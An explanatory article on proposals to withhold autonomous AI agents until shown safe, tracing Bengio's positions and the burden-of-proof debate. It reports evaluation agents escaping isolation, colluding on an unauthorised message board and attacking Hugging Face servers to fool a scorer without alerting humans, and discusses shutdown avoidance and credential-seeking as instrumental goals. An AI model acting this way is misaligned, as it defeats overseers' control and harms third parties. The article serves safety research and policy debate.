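# Proposals to withhold autonomous AI agents until they are shown to be safe

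## What would it mean to withhold AI agents until they are shown to be safe?

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions, with little or no human approval of each step. Such agents write and run software, browse the web, handle files and buy things online. Some researchers and lawmakers want to keep them out of use until the companies that build them have shown, to a high standard, that they are safe. In his May 2023 blog post *AI Scientists*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested banning powerful AI systems that act on their own in the world "unless proven safe". Other proposals sound similar but would work quite differently, because they forbid different things or require evidence from a different party.

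### One task, three systems

Suppose a web shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a programmer wants an AI system to find and fix the bug in the shop's code.

With a chatbot, the programmer pastes the code and an error message into a chat window. The model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text, returns an explanation and corrected code. The programmer decides whether to copy it in, runs the tests and puts the new version on the server. Nothing in the shop changes until then, so a wrong answer does harm only if a person acts on it.

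A supervised agent can contain exactly the same model, but it adds a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. The scaffold passes the model the goal and a list of available commands. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, and the scaffold runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the fault is fixed or the budget runs out. Before running any command that would change something, the scaffold pauses and shows it to the programmer, who accepts or refuses it.

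Without the pause, the agent is unsupervised. Overnight it reads the code, reproduces the double charge, edits two files, installs a missing package, reruns the tests and puts the repaired version on the live server. The programmer can read the log in the morning, but if the agent got the cause wrong, the faulty fix will have been affecting customers since midnight.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) made a similar comparison in more steps. They imagined one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and varied the user's role while keeping the model, tools and computer the same. At the lowest of their five levels, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At the fourth, the user only clears obstacles and approves consequential actions, and at the fifth, the user can only read a log or use an emergency off-switch. On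 this view, autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to check in before every action, or let a program whose only tool is a calculator run unattended for days. Most agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks.

The line between supervised and unsupervised agents is less clear than the example suggests. A programmer who has approved two hundred commands may stop reading them, and Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the open problems of their fourth level. They add that if an agent needs only a simple approval to do something, its risks are close to those of an agent that needs none. Researchers also measure autonomy in different ways. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by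 how much the model controls what the program does, and at the top of their scale the model writes and runs new code. A bug-fixing agent that waits for approval at each step is not fully autonomous on Feng and colleagues' scale, but it could rank near the top of Mitchell and Ghosh's.

The scaffold affects an agent's safety as well as its usefulness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which agents were more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models used as chatbots. Evidence that a chatbot is safe therefore does not show that an agent built on the same model is safe.

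Agents have improved fastest at work that a computer can check. In March, Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert some 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.6. By November, the abilities were also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation nonprofit METR. Models' judgement lags behind. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

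Many businesses have adopted AI agents without waiting for them to be shown to be safe. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 per cent of respondents from large organisations reported scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The accounting firm EY surveyed 1,754 senior leaders and found that 41 per cent of their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions (*Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings*, 2026).

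### Deployment, misalignment and the burden of proof

Deployment means putting a system to use. It is external when customers get access, and internal when the company that built the system uses it for its own work. Kwon and Casper argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that internal use can have higher stakes. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or start training runs, which customers' chatbots cannot do. Internal use also tends to come first. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before their release. A rule that applies only once a system is on sale would not cover this earlier use.

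An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. For example, an agent told to stop double charges could do so by switching off the checkout page. That would be effective but unwanted, even though no intruder had misused the agent and its code had not crashed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment more broadly to include conflict with human values or norms, which may be those of a developer, a user or society as a whole. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways misalignment can arise. People may state the goal badly, as in the checkout example, or they may state it well and the system may learn a slightly different goal, which produces the right behaviour throughout training and safety testing but the wrong behaviour afterwards. The second problem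 is harder for anyone who has to certify an agent, because an agent that had learned the wrong goal would still produce good test results.

The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence. Either the developer has to show that the system is safe, or the regulator has to show that it is dangerous. Who carries the burden hardly matters when the evidence is overwhelming, but it decides the outcome when the evidence is thin. An agent about which little is known goes on sale if the burden is on the regulator, but is withheld if it is on the developer.

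### Five rules, from strictest to mildest

A permanent ban would not require developers to show that their agents are safe, because no evidence could lift it. It would treat the developer of a flawless bug-fixing agent the same as the developer of a reckless one. The word "unless" in Bengio's 2023 proposal distinguishes it from a permanent ban.

A ban on building takes effect before a developer starts to train or assemble the agent. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to avoid fully autonomous agents altogether, and think that semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk. Bengio and colleagues propose either not building superintelligent agents, meaning agents with abilities beyond those of humans, or first finding a way to make them safe by design. A developer who chose the second option would have to show that the agent was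 safe before building it. This is hard because there would be no finished agent to test, and the evidence would be limited to theory and experiments on weaker systems.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considers requiring licences to develop the most capable models, as a complement to licences to deploy them, because someone may steal or leak a model before its developer deploys it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against developing artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, would also involve the courts. Developers who could not show that a powerful model is safe enough to avoid being classed as "abnormally dangerous" would face stricter liability for the harm it caused.

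The rule closest to Bengio's wording bans developers from deploying an agent until they prove it is safe. They may build the agent and study it in confinement, but they may not put it to use without that proof, however long it takes and however little evidence of danger anyone has found. How much the rule forbids depends heavily on whether "deployment" includes internal use. If it does not, developers can keep using an unproven agent on their own servers indefinitely.

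Approval on the strength of a safety case leaves the burden with the developer and asks for less. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024) traces the method to six industries in the United Kingdom and sorts the possible arguments about AI into four kinds. Applied to the web shop, they would run roughly as follows:

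- Inability: the agent lacks the skill or the access to do serious damage.
- Control: it could do damage, but the safeguards around it would prevent that.
- Trustworthiness: it could do damage even so, but there is good reason to think it would not.
- Deference: other AI systems, which people have grounds to trust, judge it to be safe.

The developer submits the case before deployment, and a regulator accepts or rejects it. Because the case concerns a particular setting, a regulator could approve the agent for work on a copy of the shop's code but not on the live server. The idea has had support from inside the industry. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing, and that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also testified in favour of a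 licensing regime.

The mildest rule lets developers release an agent unless a regulator shows that it is dangerous, which is roughly how ordinary software reaches the market. The regulator has to find the evidence, often after release, and the agent stays in use in the meantime. This rule prevents vague fears from keeping a useful product off the market, but it puts the burden of proof on the party that knows least. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, cites Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* case at the International Court of Justice for the point that it makes sense to reverse the burden of proof when damage may be irreversible, because the party that creates the threat may hold most of the information about it. The information gap is widest for agents that developers use internally. Kwon and Casper observe that regulators cannot reliably find out on their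 own which of these systems exist.

### What "proven safe" can mean

A mathematical proof establishes that a precisely stated claim holds in every case the claim covers. For the web shop, it might show that the repaired program charges each order exactly once, whatever the customer clicks. That proof would cover the program but not the agent that repaired it. To prove the agent safe, someone would first have to specify mathematically which effects are acceptable and how the agent's actions cause them. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) divides the job into finding a statement that would be evidence of safety if it were true, and then proving that statement. Finding the statement may well be harder than proving it. The most common work of this kind on machine learning, "certified robustness", aims to prove that a model's output stays the same when someone alters the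 input slightly. That is a much narrower result than a proof that an agent will not alter the checkout page.

A bound on the probability of harm allows for accidents but limits how often they can happen. Wasil and colleagues give the example of American nuclear rules, under which a reactor design must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Bengio proposed something similar for single actions, in which an action is blocked if its estimated probability of causing major harm exceeds a tiny limit that people have chosen. The unit matters because small risks per action can add up. If an agent takes a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. Applying a bound also requires a way to estimate the probability, and Bengio complained in 2023 that the methods for training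 the most capable AI, unlike those for building bridges or nuclear plants, gave no quantitative guarantee.

"Proof" can also mean evidence that convinces a competent judge, as in a courtroom. It need not include a theorem or a single number. Wasil and colleagues would have regulators examine how a model behaves, what goes on inside it and how it was trained, as well as the developer's information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to an emergency. For the bug-fixing agent, the evidence might include its results on thousands of planted faults and a record of the bad commands that a monitor caught. This standard is the easiest to meet but also the easiest to get wrong, because the judge may lack the expertise or may see only what the developer chose to submit.

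A mathematical proof, a probability estimate and a safety case can support one another. A proof that a sealed test environment has no way out could help to justify a probability, and both could go into a safety case. But a rule has to settle which of them is enough, and that choice can affect how strict the rule is. If "unless proven safe" requires a mathematical proof covering whatever an agent might do in the open world, the rule currently bans all deployment, because no developer has such a proof. The rule is very close to approval by safety case if it instead requires evidence that would convince a competent judge. The answers to most of the disputed questions about withholding agents, from how much a test result shows to what would be lost through delay, depend on which standard a speaker has in mind.

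## What did Yoshua Bengio propose in 2023, and what does he propose now?

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. For most of his career he expected human-level AI to take decades. In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, an essay for Time magazine, he dates his change of mind to January 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot alarmed him less than how much progress private companies had already made. Four months later he published the post that suggested withholding powerful agents. He has restated the idea many times since, but he has changed what he would forbid and what evidence would persuade him to allow it.

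### The post of May 2023

Bengio's post of 7 May 2023 starts from the alignment problem. An agent told to cure cancer has to set its own intermediate goals, and its developers cannot foresee all of them. Bengio expected one of these goals to be avoiding shutdown, since an agent that is switched off cannot cure cancer, and he thought an agent might deceive people to stay on.

Bengio proposed a way to benefit from AI without first solving the alignment problem. Much of what people want from AI is knowledge, such as how a disease works or which materials could capture carbon dioxide. A system modelled on an ideal scientist could supply that knowledge without having goals or acting in the world, and people would decide how to use it.

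Bengio wrote that this argument "would suggest a policy banning powerful autonomous AI systems" unless someone proved them safe, but he did not draft a law or define "powerful". He made two separate claims: that agents are dangerous because they could have unforeseen goals, and that holding them back would sacrifice little because an AI scientist that does not act would still be useful. A reader could accept the first claim and doubt the second, because much useful work consists of acting. Bengio conceded in the original post that his AI scientists could not wash dishes or build gadgets.

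He also doubted that governments could deliver such a policy. Guidelines for safe AI would not stop people who wanted a military or commercial advantage, or the few who would like AI to replace humanity. Stopping them would take more coordination than international politics usually achieves, and Bengio wondered whether the current world order was suited to it. He found some encouragement in existing agreements on nuclear power and human cloning. He also hoped that laws against AI's nearer harms, such as disinformation, would create institutions that governments could later use against larger harms.

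### The revised text

Bengio has revised the text on his website since he first published it. In the original, the AI scientist both built theories and answered questions. Now it only builds theories, and a second neural network, which learns solely from the first, answers the questions. Bengio calls this second network the "AI Agent", even though it may only answer questions.

The name fits when the question is "how do I achieve this goal?" Suppose the owner of the web shop asks the network how to stop the double charges, carries out the first step of the answer, reports the result and asks again. The owner is still in charge. If a scaffold sends the questions and carries out the steps instead, the same network is running the shop's repairs by itself. Question answering, which the original post had treated as safe, is therefore a borderline case in the revision. This is a problem for any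 ban on agents, since a few lines of code could turn a permitted question-answerer into a forbidden agent. Two months after the original post, Bengio told the US Senate that a program called AutoGPT had already turned ChatGPT into a system that took actions on the internet with no person in between.

The other addition is a way for an agent to get permission to act. Bengio complained that current safety tests are spot checks that cover only a finite number of questions. He suggested checking each action just before the agent takes it. People could not keep up with that, so the AI scientist would estimate the probability that an action would cause major harm, and the system would reject the action if that probability was above a limit people had set.

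For example, suppose the shop's agent proposes to delete a table of customer records that looks like an old copy. The evidence fits two theories. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that the table is a spare, and a 0.1 per cent chance that it is the only copy and deleting it would ruin the business. Weighting each theory by its probability gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, so if the limit is one in a million, the check blocks the deletion. A system that relied on only the more likely theory would put the risk at zero and delete the table, which is the failure that worried Bengio about existing training methods. If the agent then found a verified backup, the estimated risk would fall and the check might allow the deletion.

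The original wording would have kept out any agent that had not been proven safe. The numerical limit applies to each action instead, so an agent that nobody has proved safe could do the harmless part of its work and be stopped from doing the rest. A government could tighten or relax the rule by changing the number.

The check would still require proof, but about the estimates instead of the agent. Someone would have to show that the estimates are accurate for rare disasters, where there is the least experience to test them against. Bengio also did not settle which people would choose the limit. He presented the check as "another option" beside the ban, so the revision contains both the strict rule and a possible way of relaxing it.

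### Two statements to the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Bengio testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) he called for "banning powerful AI systems that are not convincingly safe". He dropped the word "autonomous", so the phrase covered all powerful systems, and "convincingly safe" is a lower standard than proven safe. He also told the senators that no advanced AI system of the time was demonstrably safe against a loss of human control. Read literally, the two statements together could have led to a ban on every leading model then in use, although Bengio also said that scrutiny should increase with the severity of the risk.

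In his more detailed suggestions, Bengio wanted governments to limit the ability of highly capable systems to act in the world, for instance through the internet. He also wanted strict requirements or outright bans on developing very advanced AI with methods known to produce goals that nobody chose, until there was "clear evidence" of safety. His example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. This rule would have been far-reaching because it would have applied to how companies train systems, long before release. It would also have covered the agents of 2026, because companies now use reinforcement learning to teach models to act, as Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*

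In the rest of his testimony, Bengio proposed requiring licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems. Developers would document their safety analysis before training and before and after deployment. A treaty and a United Nations agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would set common standards. Bengio was not quite consistent about how strict the rules should be. In the written testimony he asked for more scrutiny than the drug, transport or nuclear industries face, but in *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, the summary on his blog, he pointed to those industries simply as models.

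Bengio gave his fullest account of the burden of proof at a Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023. In the *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he wrote that regulators should consider a potentially dangerous system "unsafe until proven safe", as they do with a new drug. The rule would apply to AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe if misused or if humans lost control of it. Developers would have to demonstrate safety before fully training such a system and before deploying it.

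One of Bengio's reasons for placing the burden of proof on companies does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is. A company gains little by looking for faults if finding them is the government's job, but it has a commercial reason to pay for safety research if it cannot proceed until it has shown that its system is safe. This argument works only if companies can meet the standard. An impossible standard would give them a reason to move abroad or lobby against the law, which may be why Bengio also wanted international agreements that might shut non-signatories out of the AI supply chain.

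Bengio asked for "appropriate scientific evidence" that a system would be "sufficiently safe", so "proven" did not mean mathematically proved. He accepted that perfect safety might never be achievable and therefore wanted further layers of defence, including an off-switch that a regulator could trigger and the developer could not reverse. This amounts to approval by safety case, but is stricter, because part of the case would have to be ready before the system existed.

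The comparison with drugs is weakest here, because a drug company has a finished molecule to test. Bengio's rule, like any ban on building, would leave an AI developer with no finished system to test. Bengio acknowledged that people often do not know an advanced system's properties until they have built it. To deal with this, he proposed treating the amount of computing power used in training as a rough sign of danger. That helps a regulator decide which projects to examine, but it gives the developer no evidence of safety.

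### The alternative becomes the main project

In February 2025 Bengio and twelve co-authors published a paper on Scientist AI, which develops the 2023 idea. The revised post had split off the question-answering part and called it an agent. The paper puts that part back inside the scientist and adds design measures meant to stop it from acquiring goals.

Bengio and colleagues also argue more explicitly for caution in the paper by appealing to the precautionary principle, which they apply to risks that are extremely severe and whose likelihood nobody can establish. They point out that scientists have applied it to research that makes viruses more dangerous and to proposals to engineer the climate. They also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from superhuman AI above 10 per cent. These surveys record how worried experts are and do not measure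 the risk, but the argument does not need a measurement because it rests on the likelihood being unknown.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" takes a milder tone towards lawmakers than the Senate statements. It is meant to "motivate researchers, developers, and policymakers" to favour the safer path. It also proposes that if society "chooses to go ahead" with human-level agents despite the risks, Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail that checks what those agents propose to do. Bengio described the same arrangement in his Time essay, where he also remarked that most countries were more interested in speeding AI up than in regulating it. A guardrail is attractive in those conditions because a company can install one without waiting for a law.

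On 3 June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, to build the system. LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that leading models were learning to deceive, preserve themselves and pursue goals their makers did not intend. It started with $30 million and more than 15 researchers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). Its backers included the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Bengio has never argued that people should give up agents permanently, and in *Introducing LawZero* he wrote that after the guardrail he wants to find out whether the same foundation could be used to design agents that are inherently safe.

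LawZero's funding grew quickly. On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, which LawZero (2026) plans to spend on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. The ministers spoke as much about industry as about safety. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of strengthening "sovereign AI capacity", and its industry minister, Mélanie Joly, of good jobs. LawZero describes itself as insulated from market pressures. Public money helps with that, but it also makes the laboratory depend on governments with aims of their own. Bengio had told Fortune in January that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands. He hopes to prevent this with a board that includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (Sharon Goldman, *AI ‘godfather’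 Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, 2026).

### Back to the burden of proof

In a September 2025 address to the UN Security Council, Bengio asked for much more research on safe AI and for "substantial oversight and control" by governments, according to the United Nations record. He returned a year later with a far more demanding request.

In between, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, which studied the incident. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred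 together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not regard the uncertainty as reassuring either.

Two days later, on 23 September, Bengio told the Security Council that developers "must demonstrate to independent experts" that both training and deploying a system would be safe. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* he also called for licences, compulsory liability insurance and the reporting of all security incidents. This is close to his position of December 2023, which also required developers to show that a system was safe before training it and before deploying it. He has added insurance and an emphasis on experts who are independent of the companies. As in the Senate statements, the rule applies to any system that could cause large-scale harm, although the incidents Bengio described to the Council all involved agents.

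The Council did not agree on regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global rules, arguing that nobody can effectively regulate a technology that is not yet fully understood, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), a Hungarian news report. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged stronger regulatory frameworks. Bengio thinks the lack of understanding that Kratsios describes is a reason to delay the systems rather than the rules. A rule that makes developers show that their agents are safe requires less understanding from the regulator than one that specifies how to build a safe agent, though it still requires people who can tell good evidence from bad.

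### More hope for the science, less for the politics

Bengio told Goldman in January 2026 that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. He said the work at LawZero had since raised his optimism "by a big margin", and he was now very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals. He was still confident after the summer's incidents. On 8 October, in an open letter to the staff of the leading AI companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he wrote that he had "never been more confident" of being on a path to AI that stays under human control.

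This optimism is about technology, and Bengio has become gloomier about whether anyone will withhold agents in the meantime. In 2023 he hoped that early regulation would make further regulation easier. In the October letter he did not believe that governments were on track to regulate sufficiently in time, even though the companies themselves were asking for rules. He recalled the American offer of 1946 to place atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year. So he asked researchers who put safety first to leave their employers, which they could do without a law. He wrote that LawZero lacked time and people like them.

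His confidence deserves some caution as evidence, because he heads the project and expressed it in a letter that is also a recruitment appeal. Goldman reports that Bengio admits few others who work on catastrophic risk share it. Bengio has also described how easily this kind of judgement goes wrong. He told the laboratories' staff that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to carry on with work he loved.

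The letter also says "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable," which is hard to reconcile with the revised post. A guardrail with a tiny limit still accepts some risk, and a limit of zero would block nearly everything, because a system that represents its uncertainty accurately will seldom estimate the chance of disaster at exactly zero. Bengio may have meant only that the risks companies now take are far too high. But a law based on his proposal would need a specific limit, and in more than three years of public statements he has left that choice to others.

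## Why hold agents back instead of fixing problems after release?

Software companies normally release products with faults and fix the faults as users report them. Supporters of withholding AI agents give four main reasons not to do the same with agents: agents may pick up dangerous goals in training, their first serious failure may be irreversible, other hazardous technologies have to meet a standard before use, and competition pushes developers to release too early. It is possible to accept one of these arguments without the others, and they do not all support the same rule.

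### Goals that nobody chose

In his September 2026 post on why agents lie and cheat, Bengio traces the behaviour to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate an enormous body of human writing. The people who wrote it were pursuing goals, and the patterns the model reproduces include those goals. Staying alive and keeping control of one's circumstances are common themes in that writing.

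Developers then train the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reasoning its way to answers a computer can check, completing tasks with software tools, and behaving in ways human raters approve of. Each reward adjusts the network to make similar behaviour more likely. The rewards stop when training ends, but the system keeps acting as if they were still coming, and it chooses actions based on their effects.

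Some goals help an agent achieve almost any other goal, so it can adopt them without being told to. Researchers call these instrumental goals. One is avoiding shutdown, which Bengio already expected of agents in 2023. Another is collecting passwords, since access to more systems would help the web shop's agent with its repair and with nearly any other task. Bengio also expects larger models trained for longer to get better at finding such means, which would make misbehaviour more severe as capability grows.

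Bengio doubts that a better reward would solve the problem, according to TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), an Italian summary of the post. He argues that developers cannot describe every acceptable behaviour precisely, and that a more capable agent may get better at exploiting readings of the rules that they did not intend. If that is right, a repair after release removes the one behaviour that came to light but leaves in place the process that produced it. Bengio and colleagues also argued in 2025 that even a goal as ordinary as human self-preservation would be a serious danger in an agent with superhuman abilities, which could run many copies of itself in parallel.

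Bengio presents these claims as hypotheses. When he writes that a system "seeks" something, he means it in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight. The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an agent will do something because it would be useful. If developers have rewarded an agent only for short tasks, it may have learned habits that work within those tasks, with no plans beyond them. Developers may also find ways to train out the bad habits. Bengio thinks a different way of training could correct the problem, so his argument counts more against agents built by today's methods than against agents in general.

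### Failures that nobody can repair

Fixing problems after release works only if people survive the first serious failure and can still correct its cause. Bengio and colleagues describe the worst outcome as a possibly irreversible loss of human control. Even a much smaller failure may be impossible to fix if the developer has published the model's parameters, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

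Suppose, using invented figures, that holding an agent back for a year would cost society $10 million in lost benefits, and that the agent has a 20 per cent chance of a fault that would do $5 million of damage before the developer repaired it. The expected loss from releasing it now is 20 per cent of $5 million, or $1 million. That is a tenth of the cost of waiting, so the developer should release the agent and repair any fault that appears.

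Suppose instead that the agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, with a loss of $10 billion. The expected loss from immediate release is $100 million. If a year of safety work would halve the chance, the expected loss falls to $50 million, or $60 million including the $10 million cost of delay. Waiting is therefore better, even though the disaster is twenty times less likely than the ordinary fault.

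In general, delay is worth its cost when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *D*,

where *p* is the chance of disaster if the agent is released now, *q* is the chance after the delay, *L* is the loss and *D* is the cost of waiting. With these figures, the year has to reduce the chance by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If it reduced it only from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent, waiting would save $5 million and cost $10 million. An irreversible danger is therefore not enough to justify withholding an agent. The time has to produce knowledge that makes the agent safer, and a ban during which nobody learned anything would merely postpone the same gamble.

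A large enough *L*, such as one might assign to human extinction, can justify almost any delay at almost any probability, so opponents can fairly ask for some evidence that the probability is more than a guess.

Defenders of fixing problems after release can also reply that smaller failures usually come before disasters, and that developers learn from them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* set out a plan for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The company also slowed some of its research, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). This is roughly how defenders say repair should work, although OpenAI had not released the model involved. Ajeya Cotra, one of the incident's outside investigators, is less comfortable relying on repair. The subtitle of Cotra's personal account, Planned Obsolescence's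 *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Nobody knows how many survivable failures will come before one that is not survivable, so nobody knows how far to rely on repair.

### The comparison with bridges

Companies must show that a drug or a new type of aircraft is safe before selling the drug or flying passengers in the aircraft. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI systems at least as critical to safety should meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, they would require developers to show that their systems meet those standards.

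They use bridges to illustrate what such standards can achieve. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the later failure rate was below 0.4 per cent per decade. That is a more than sixtyfold improvement, although the two figures come from different sources and may not measure exactly the same thing.

Dalrymple and colleagues credit the improvement in bridge safety to a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering. But people built bridges before the theory was ready and put up with a great many collapses, so the example supports withholding agents less than it seems to. It supports the claim that a dangerous technology can become very safe once engineers understand it, but it does not show that a ban would have made them understand it sooner.

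Agents are also harder to predict than bridges. An engineer can calculate how much load a beam will bear from the known properties of steel, but developers have no comparable theory for working out what a trained network will do in a new situation. Supporters of withholding will see this as a reason to wait. Opponents will answer that it makes the standard impossible to meet, so applying "the same rules as for bridges" would in practice ban agents. Agents can also fail on a larger scale. A collapse harms the people on or under one bridge, whereas thousands of copies of a model can share a fault and act on it in the same week.

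Drugs are a closer parallel in that regulators approve them based on trials in people, so limited use comes before approval. This parallel supports small supervised trials of agents more than it supports keeping agents in the laboratory until they are proven safe.

### Pressure from competitors

Suppose two companies each have an agent that needs six more months of safety work. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other. If only one waits, it loses the market and the public gets an unproven agent anyway. Each company has a reason to release early whatever its rival does, even if each would prefer that both wait. Unlike individual good intentions, a rule that binds both companies removes this reason.

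In September 2026 OpenAI said it did not believe the AI industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). Companies rarely say this about their own industry. The statement makes more sense if OpenAI thinks it cannot safely slow down far on its own, although its partial slowdown after July suggests that competition allows some restraint.

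One objection to holding agents back is that no rule binds every developer. According to Defense One (2026), the big companies' products are generally only a few months ahead of open-weight models. In the same article, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI warned that models as capable as the one behind the Hugging Face attack were on course to become widely available. If a law held back only the leading companies, less careful developers might overtake them during the delay.

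Even if a rule could bind every developer, the competition argument would not favor withholding agents over other safety rules. Any rule that applies equally to all developers removes the competitive advantage of skipping the precautions it requires. Compulsory insurance or a fixed set of tests would also do this, with less delay. The competition argument is a reason to apply the same safety rule to every developer, but supporters of withholding still need one of the other arguments to justify such a strict rule.

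### The break-in at Hugging Face

In February, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns about AI had been only theoretical until that year. A case that July provided far more evidence for these concerns than any earlier case.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent received a program with a particular weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The task was unintentionally impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation.

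*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, gaining control of servers and reaching private records. Most of the attack took place on 11 July. Early the next day, many of the agents' runs ended abruptly, probably because something outside the agents stopped them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

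The agents were apparently trying to get a passing mark. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks, but they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using any such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

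The investigators also looked at the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 66 as interested more broadly in gaining credentials or access to shared infrastructure. We would expect this broader interest if the argument about instrumental goals is right, since such access is useful for many purposes.

A simple drive to survive would not explain why some agents deliberately risked or ended their own runs to obtain information for the others. Several of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing, so they may have thought they had little to lose. But others helped when they expected no benefit to their own task. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, which might explain this behaviour. Bengio's causal account fits much of what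 happened, but it has not been tested against these events because the inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. The investigators found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

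The investigation behind these findings was unusually limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model involved, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any removal that mattered to their conclusions. One reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called for the access and editorial independence that the US transport safety board has when it investigates accidents. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail. A rule on release would not close this gap with aviation.

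METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies before the break-in, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were sharing answers to a web research task and were not supposed to be able to write to the internet.

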